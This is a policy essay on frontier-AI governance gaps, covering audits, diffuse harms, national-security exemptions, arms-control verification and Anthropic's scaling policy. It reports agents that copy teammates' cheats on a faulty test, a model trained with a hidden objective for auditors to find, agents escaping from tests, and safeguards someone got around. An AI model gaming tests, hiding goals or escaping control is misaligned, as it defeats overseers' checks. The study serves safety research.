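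Even auditors with complete access to a frontier model could not put a firm upper limit on what it can do, or show that its good behaviour in tests will continue in conditions it has never encountered. These gaps are structural for now, because no law can supply methods that nobody has invented. A regulator that cannot verify such a claim can accept the developer's judgement or, as a precaution, restrict what the model may do until better evidence exists.

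Secrecy makes it hard to tell how large the scientific problem is. Anthropic can read its models' internal states to look for evaluation awareness, but an outside tester without that access must rely mainly on what the models write and do. Outside researchers might find better methods if they could work on the models directly.

Blind audits would help show whether auditors are held back more by limited access or by gaps in the science. A developer would train some models with hidden faults and others without, and auditors with different amounts of access would try to tell them apart. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a small version in 2025, with one model and four teams. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, and the team with only ordinary access did not. Access would be the main obstacle if that result held for frontier models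 and for faults that arise by accident. If auditors with full access regularly missed the faults, the main obstacle would be scientific.

Developers could also let auditors compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar situations in real use, while protecting users' privacy. If the failure rates matched over several generations of models, evaluation awareness would matter less than the 96% figure suggests. Testers could also retest old models with newer methods and count how often they find capabilities the original tests missed. If they rarely did, regulators could put more trust in findings that a model lacks a capability.

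## Can rules reach harms that no single developer causes?

Most rules on frontier AI attach duties to a particular model or its developer. This works when someone can trace the damage to one of them, which is often impossible when many models and companies cause harm together. Even an auditor who understood one model perfectly could miss such harm.

Suppose employers use AI instead of hiring 20,000 junior staff who would each have earned $50,000 a year. The lost wages would reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold within a year. But the Act counts only property damage from a single incident, and these losses are wages, spread across thousands of separate decisions not to advertise a job. Lowering the threshold to $1 million would therefore not bring them under the Act.

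### Misuse, accidents and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes three sources of risk: misuse, accidents and structure. Misuse is when someone uses AI to do harm, and an accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. One person or company could have greatly reduced either danger by acting differently. A risk is structural when changing one actor's behaviour would leave it about the same, because the technology has changed the incentives everyone faces. The paper compares structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

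For example, AI might make it easier to track missile submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack might then strike early in a crisis, even if every AI system had worked as designed.

Structural harms and harms caused by a single developer can overlap. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The cause was partly structural, yet an ordinary rule requiring working emergency braking would have helped. Rules on individual companies fail only when the harm would continue even if every company obeyed them.

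### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Harm from interactions between AI agents is the easiest kind of diffuse harm to study in a laboratory. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct program. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

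Some agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

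A developer that tested these agents one at a time would measure the 7% rate. In a team of 16 agents that each cheat independently at that rate, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If the automatic check accepts the cheat and 94% of the agents that see it also cheat, about two-thirds of agents across all such teams will cheat in the next round. This is only a rough guide, because real agents working on the same problem would not act independently, but it shows how a low individual rate can produce a high group rate without any change to the model.

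The company running the agents can also raise the rate of cheating by accident. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

The results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Training may also prevent the problem, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

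Much of this gap could be closed. Testers can show a model other agents' graded work, as Vaid recommends, and companies can run hidden tests before they mark anything as accepted. Early warnings also help. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked "accepted" in the record.

However, testers cannot try every combination of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone varies the instructions. A developer also doesn't know which other companies' agents its model will interact with after release. Group tests can only sample the possible interactions, and the sample may miss the harmful ones.

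### Developers, deployers and users

Responsibility can be unclear even when only one AI system is involved, because several companies usually contribute to it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026) studied British rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. They found that regulators usually assume the regulated firm knows and can control the risks of its own activity.

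Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide on loans. The developer knows the model's general weaknesses but not that a bank will use it for lending. A software company, the deployer, adapts the model for banks but may have less technical skill than the developer. The bank, as the user, knows its customers and tells the agent to reduce defaults, but not how to do it. If the agent starts refusing sound applicants from one neighbourhood, each company may still have checked its own part reasonably well.

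Reed and colleagues give three reasons the bank might not have foreseen the harm. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know they created a risk, or the risk may appear only when their separate contributions interact. Making the bank pay for everything would be simple, but it would hold the bank responsible for faults it could neither see nor fix. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties that match what they know and control.

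Better laws can solve much of this problem. A statute could require developers to disclose known weaknesses and deployers to test the adapted system. Where several companies share responsibility, it could let the victim claim the full amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. The EU's revised product liability rules already do this for injury, damaged property and lost data, but they would not help someone wrongly refused a loan. The third reason is harder to address through law, because companies cannot disclose an interaction that nobody has found.

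### Young people's jobs

In the loan example, the victim at least knows which bank refused the application. Someone who never gets a first job may not know whether AI contributed, and economists don't know either.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

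European evidence looks more reassuring. Economists at the European Central Bank concluded in March that AI was not yet replacing jobs in Europe, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). The Banque de France (2026) analysed a survey of euro-area firms and found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. The French Treasury sees signs of a slowdown for young workers but thinks that studies cannot yet determine the total effect (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). It also warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

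These findings can all be true, because total employment can hold steady while companies hire fewer beginners. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the American gap. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the year interest rates rose sharply, and expensive borrowing may have hurt some of the same occupations, such as software development. But the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, which a rise in rates three years earlier does not easily explain.

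Even if AI caused the whole gap, the study would show only that about 19 of every 100 expected jobs were missing. It could not show who would have got those jobs, or which employers and developers they might sue.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Some researchers fear that job losses would be the start of a wider loss of human control over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on what they call "gradual disempowerment", that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover.

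Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff will have higher costs than its rivals, so even managers who would rather keep their staff have a reason to replace them. Workers then lose the leverage that strikes gave them, and governments rely less on their taxes. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and more of the advice that officials act on. Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in the others, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible.

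In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that all of them would lose power. Some people would still own companies and AI systems and receive the income, and governments could tax any money that AI systems somehow earned for themselves. The critic therefore thinks it more likely that a small group of people ends up with most of the power. The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition push them aside, at least if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Because the process is gradual, society would also have time to understand it and respond.

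A co-author of the paper replied that shares and tax revenue depend on a state that enforces property rights, so everything would rest on the state continuing to serve its citizens. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends the money. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed.

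Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. People may even act before the threat is real, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank by all withdrawing their money. His argument makes an unopposed decline look unlikely, but opposition can fail or do damage of its own.

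These are strong objections to the claim that everyone will lose control. They are less reassuring to a legislator, because the critic's alternative outcome, extreme concentration of power, could also result from lawful business decisions.

### Which risks the rules leave out

Few frontier AI rules cover harms that no single developer causes. SB 53 and most company safety frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" mentions effects on "society as a whole", but it covers only risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and each developer assesses only its own models. The Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include unemployment or concentration of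 power.

Experts consider some of the omitted risks serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both under current practice and with cost-effective safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

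The same research group then searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, and of another 100 chosen at random from the next 900, to see what they say about these risks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Unmitigated?*). The table combines the two studies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under current practice | Chance with safeguards | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
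|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% | 0% |
| Environmental harm | Above 12% | 12% | 16% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 11% | 11% | 3% |

The percentages are the experts' opinions, and the definition of catastrophe is broad. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so an 11% chance of unemployment causing such a loss is far less alarming than an 11% chance of a million deaths. The experts also had to imagine the safeguards themselves.

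The survey's estimates for five risks stayed above 10% even with safeguards, and three of those risks are largely diffuse: environmental harm, inequality and concentration of power. This doesn't show that diffuse harms are harder to control, because the estimate for competitive races, which are just as diffuse, fell by more than half, a bigger proportional drop than for weapons. The survey is better evidence that rule-makers neglect these harms than that rules cannot reach them.

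Among the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk in their annual reports. Only 1% mentioned risks from interacting agents and 4% mentioned loss of human agency, while 41% mentioned discrimination. The sample leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it. Some risks also went unmentioned because companies use annual reports mainly to tell investors what could hurt the company, and a company may profit from the concentration of power.

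Standard reporting rules could change that. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar European companies.

### Laws that never mention AI

Governments also have older ways of dealing with diffuse harm. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that American power plants could emit, because it caused acid rain. Officials measured the gas at each plant and issued tradable permits, and nobody had to prove which plant had damaged which lake.

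Tax, labour, competition and election law can likewise work without tracing a harm to a particular model. A government can tax profits and support people who are out of work whatever the cause. This is a good answer to the problem of attribution, and it makes a special AI law unnecessary for many purposes. But these laws have gaps too:

- **Tax:** Payroll taxes provide about a third of American federal revenue, so revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Congress could tax capital more heavily instead.
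- **Labour:** Large American employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but not of a decision to stop hiring. Unemployment insurance generally requires previous earnings, so it misses the young people who never got a first job.
- **Competition:** American law forbids companies to agree on prices. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating, which leaves no obvious agreement to prosecute. The law also allows a company to dominate a market by having the best product.
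- **Elections:** Campaign rules mostly cover spending and advertising. They have little to say about millions of voters each asking a chatbot for advice.

Most of these gaps can be closed. Legislators wrote the laws for dismissals and secret deals between people, and can extend those laws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle within a country is usually that regulators lack resources and competence, which money can improve. Taxing AI companies may be harder if they can move to a rival country.

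More fundamentally, this approach relies on a government that still answers to its citizens. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* describes how specialists in one field tend to hand the problem to another. Economists expect the state to regulate the economy, and others expect culture to keep the state in check, but the economy, the state and culture may all be coming to rely less on people at the same time. If that happened, existing law would weaken just when people needed it most, and the gap would be structural. There is little evidence of this so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no general loss of jobs, and people can still vote whether or not they have a job. For now, the older laws, if updated, are a better defence against diffuse harm than the frontier AI statutes.

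### What would settle the question

Researchers could repeat Vaid's experiments with teams of agents that run on different companies' models, then compare the results with records from real workplaces. If tests on small groups predicted how large deployments behave, regulators could require those tests before release. If the results changed with every new combination of models, regulators would have to rely on monitoring agents after release.

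To test whether AI reduces junior hiring, economists could compare similar firms that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, such as a supplier's phased rollout. A drop in junior hiring soon after each adoption would be much stronger evidence than a gap between occupations.

Influence is harder to measure than sulphur dioxide emissions because it has no standard unit like the tonne. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set out, including distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them and finding the point beyond which people could not recover their influence. Governments could begin with figures that they or researchers can already collect, such as the share of national income paid in wages and how often new laws match what most voters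 want. If the wage share fell a long way and laws still followed public opinion, the critics would have good grounds for trusting ordinary politics. Kulveit and colleagues would have the evidence they now lack if laws moved towards the interests of AI owners as the wage share fell.

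## Can governments bind themselves and each other?

Updated tax, labour and election laws protect people only if the government enforcing them also accepts limits. Governments use AI for spying and war, and usually exempt those uses from their AI laws. Each government also has a reason to refuse limits that its rivals might ignore.

### Exemptions for national security

The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If an army lends its surveillance software to the police, however, the Act covers the police's use of it. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to a defence ministry also keeps its ordinary duties for that model.

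Other rules have similar exemptions:

| Rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | National defence; governments also need not apply it to national security |
| White House rules on federal agencies' use of AI (2025) | National security systems |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from lawful federal activity |
| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | AI that nobody offers to the public in mainland China |

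The EU could not cover national security just by redrafting the Act, because its treaties leave that area to the member states. National parliaments could write their own rules. Some older law already applies, such as the laws of war, which cover a weapon whatever software it runs on. In the United States, a Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it.

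### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

A supplier can also limit what a government does with AI by putting conditions in the contract. Anthropic tried this after signing a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company supported all lawful national security uses of its Claude models except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

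In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". He argued that autonomous weapons could not yet be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. As far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

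Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would restrict its defence business. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too risky for the military to use and too important for it to do without.

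On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered the designation. The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. The ruling leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

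The department has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's chief executive, and an army cannot depend on a supplier that might refuse a request during a war. Anthropic accepts part of this. In March, it wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that its own exceptions concerned only broad categories of use.

Allowing "any lawful use" is a problem because the law has gaps. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and AI could combine such records on a scale that would once have taken thousands of analysts. Congress could settle the matter by banning the two uses or authorising them with conditions. Until it does, a supplier's conditions last only as long as the government accepts them, and the government can look for another supplier.

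### Secret tests of new models

Someone would still have to check that the government obeyed a ban. That is hard when the rules are secret, as in the federal scheme for reviewing new models. Coleman reports that classified benchmarks determine which models the scheme covers. Officials let Google, Anthropic and OpenAI review a draft in July, and encouraged companies to share covered models as close to public release as possible. Testing a model at that stage leaves little time to act on the result, and the company may already have used the model internally for months.

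Officials intervened in model releases before they finished the scheme. They reportedly imposed the June export controls after Amazon told them how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. To bring the model back, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its filters and work with officials on security. Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released them publicly on 9 July. Officials can influence a release without a licensing law, but outsiders cannot tell what standard they apply.

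When a company releases a powerful model, the public cannot tell from the release whether the model passed the government's tests, or failed them and officials accepted the risk because their own agencies wanted to use it. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid, because a government that tests models for hacking ability also employs hackers.

Some secrecy is justified. If officials published their tests of AI models' hacking skills, developers could train models to pass them and criminals could learn from them. The usual compromise is to let a few people with security clearance check officials' work on the public's behalf, but this has failed before. From 2006 a secret court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, relying on an interpretation of the law that the public could not read. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015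 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

Congress could require the government to publish how many models it reviewed, how many releases it delayed and how often it demanded stronger safeguards. It could also let an inspector from outside the agencies that use the models see the results. Those changes would close the part of the oversight gap that results from current policy choices. The rest is structural, because no outside body can force a powerful state to open its records to an auditor, as a regulator can force a company to do.

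### Why each state fears stopping alone

Governments often cite a rival to justify both their exemptions and their reluctance to regulate. A simple game between states A and B shows why. Each state chooses whether to restrain its AI developers or to race. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
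| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each, to a race, which gives them 1 each. But if B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. A is therefore better off racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each.

Now suppose the two states sign a treaty, and inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too. A cheat who is caught gets 1, as in an open race, and a cheat who escapes gets 4. The expected payoff from cheating is

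4(1 − q) + 1q = 4 − 3q

A state that keeps the treaty gets a payoff of 3 as long as its rival does too, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught, q, is less than one in three. The treaty can therefore hold even if inspectors miss some violations.

Inspectors have to be much better if the prize is larger. If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the expected payoff from cheating is 10 − 9q, and inspectors must catch at least 78% of cheats. President Trump appears to see the prize as large. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

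A leader who fears losing control of the winning system might value winning alone at only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The choice then depends on the probability p that A thinks B will restrain itself. A can expect 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so restraint is better once p is above one half. For such leaders, inspections mainly serve to reassure each side that the other has stopped.

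The game leaves out false alarms, which could wreck a treaty that both sides were keeping. It also treats the two states as equals, when one may be ahead. But it shows that the main disagreement is about how much a state would gain by winning alone.

### Who has the power to regulate

Most countries have little say in how AI is regulated. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Companies profit from releasing stronger models. States worry that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and smaller states mostly have to accept rules that others make.

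Chatham House, a British think tank, similarly argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it could regulate them at home. It says that China, the other leading power, cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Many poorer countries care more about getting access to the technology than about restricting it.

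Events in September 2026 partly contradict Chesterman, because some of the most powerful people did ask for limits. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Chesterman suspects that large companies favour regulation partly because it raises their competitors' costs, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Trump's allies. Whatever their motives, the companies could not make the American government agree, and each still had competitors to worry about. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

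### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that states compete over AI but denies that removing safety rules helps them win. Abiri rejects the three assumptions that the case for deregulation depends on: that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

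The first assumption looks weak. Abiri cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If a lead disappears that quickly, winning alone is worth less than leaders think. The main counterargument is that a short lead could matter far more than today if AI began to speed up its own development.

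On the second assumption, much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, which have usually had only small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable support for ordinary testing and reporting duties but weak evidence about a long halt, since even OpenAI's temporary pause in September hurt the company competitively.

Abiri's third point is the most useful, because some safety rules help a country even if its rival has none. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA make it harder for terrorists to build a biological weapon, no matter who trained the AI model they used. A duty to protect model weights from theft helps a leading country keep its lead. The game in the table is misleading for rules like these, because a country gives up little by adopting them and benefits even if it acts alone, so fear of China is a much better argument against slowing development than against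 regulating it.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

President Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after Trump's remarks. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calls it AI.

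Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but the plans for the dialogue grew. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help both countries without requiring either to slow down.

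The incident channel is less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Those details matter because a government can decline to talk, as Beijing did in February 2023 when the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A country might also hesitate to report an AI incident that would embarrass it or reveal an ability it would rather hide.

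At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The scope of the new agreement is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it first as applying to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. Neither description specifies how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour would technically be involved. Outsiders also could not easily check compliance, because the evidence would be inside classified systems.

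Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. So far the two countries have agreed to talk, but neither has accepted a limit that the other can verify.

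### What inspectors could establish

A treaty that limited training would need much more than a telephone line. Barnett discusses what each side could check about the other:

| What a state claims | What inspectors could do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| It has declared all its AI chips | Compare the declaration with factory and sales records | Smuggled chips |
| Its data centres are not training banned models | Monitor the chips' work, or confirm that they are switched off | Training disguised as permitted work |
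| A military base has no large cluster | Study satellite images, power supplies and purchase records | Hidden chips, if they cannot enter |
| It has no secret research programme | Interview leading researchers and notice if any disappear | Work by unknown researchers or by AI systems |
| It has deleted a model | Watch staff erase the known copies | Any other copy |

Counting chips is the most promising way to check compliance with a treaty, because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. But if a country has five million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, the missing 50,000 are enough to train some frontier models. A state that expected a treaty might also stockpile chips before the treaty took effect.

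Military sites are a problem even for a state that is obeying the treaty, because it has to convince its rival that a base contains no forbidden computing cluster without revealing what the base does contain. Satellite images and electricity use would help, because a large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling, but a base might use a lot of power for other reasons.

Proving that a developer has deleted a model's weights is harder still. Inspectors could require tamper-proof logs of every copy made during training, but someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than a spy because it controls the hardware, and it could also have made a copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so this gap is structural for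 now.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who think rivals can accept inspections usually cite nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, yet they let each other's inspectors into missile bases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles, and each side watched the other do it.

That treaty limited missiles, which inspectors could count, but let each side remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them. An AI treaty could similarly limit chips instead of models. In one respect chips are easier to track than nuclear material, because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. A 1% measurement error at a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) standard.

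The comparison fails in other ways. A state could restore an erased model from a hidden disk, but it had to build a new missile to replace one it had destroyed. Switching off AI chips would also cost much more than giving up missiles, which earned no money, because the chips do valuable civilian work. Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies build most frontier models. AI has also caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman, who has proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, points out that governments negotiated the original while the effects of those bombings were still being felt.

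The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent. It had no inspections, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments confirmed the scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected.

Even successful nuclear agreements lasted only while both sides wanted them. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

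### What would settle the question

Nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch cheating, which is q in the game. Governments could estimate it by rehearsing inspections. In 2009 Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, with officials playing the host country and the inspectors. In a similar exercise for AI, one friendly state would try to hide chips or run a forbidden training job in a declared data centre, and another would have a few weeks to find it. If the inspectors found most violations in repeated trials, the remaining obstacle to a treaty on training would be political, but if they missed most, even leaders who wanted restraint would have good reason to fear such a treaty.

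The incident channel will provide evidence sooner. AI agents have already escaped from tests in both countries, so another escape is likely. If one government promptly warned the other about an escape it could have kept secret, that would show more trust than either has so far. If each learns about the other's incidents from the press, the channel will have added little.

Congress could ban or restrict the two government uses of AI that Anthropic objected to and give an independent inspector access to classified records. If the inspector could find violations and make the department stop them, the exemption would prove to be a contingent gap, one that a law can close. If the department withheld the records and neither Congress nor the courts could force it to hand them over, rewriting the law would not close the gap.

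## What a framework can truthfully say about where its coverage ends

When a gap will not close soon, a framework can at least describe it accurately. A reader who knows that a safety policy does not cover stolen models can look for protection elsewhere. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the most useful case to study because the company rewrote it in February 2026 to admit limits that earlier versions had mentioned only in a footnote.

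### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It promised that if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. At first the company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it later removed that line. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

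The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. Many readers missed the exception, which was in a footnote, and thought the promise was unconditional.

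### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic dropped the promise in Version 3.0, mainly because one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund describe a second reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

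Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from what the company thinks every frontier developer should be able to show.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as today's, including filters and rewards for finding ways past them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
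| Well-funded teams make new weapons of these kinds | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and warn policymakers about the likeliest routes | Even these teams are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model |
| AI automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Log and analyse all critical development work, and start ambitious security research | Neither a state-backed team nor the company's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

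Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on known weapons but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". For automated research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". It says of the industry recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The word "cannot" covers two different limits here. Nobody can promise that a filter will stop every future attack, and that would still be true if Anthropic had no competitors. Anthropic's refusal to follow the industry recommendations on its own is partly a business judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be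 similar. Anthropic could do either, but it thinks doing so would make the world less safe. Readers can dispute that judgement even if they accept that no filter can be guaranteed to stop every attack.

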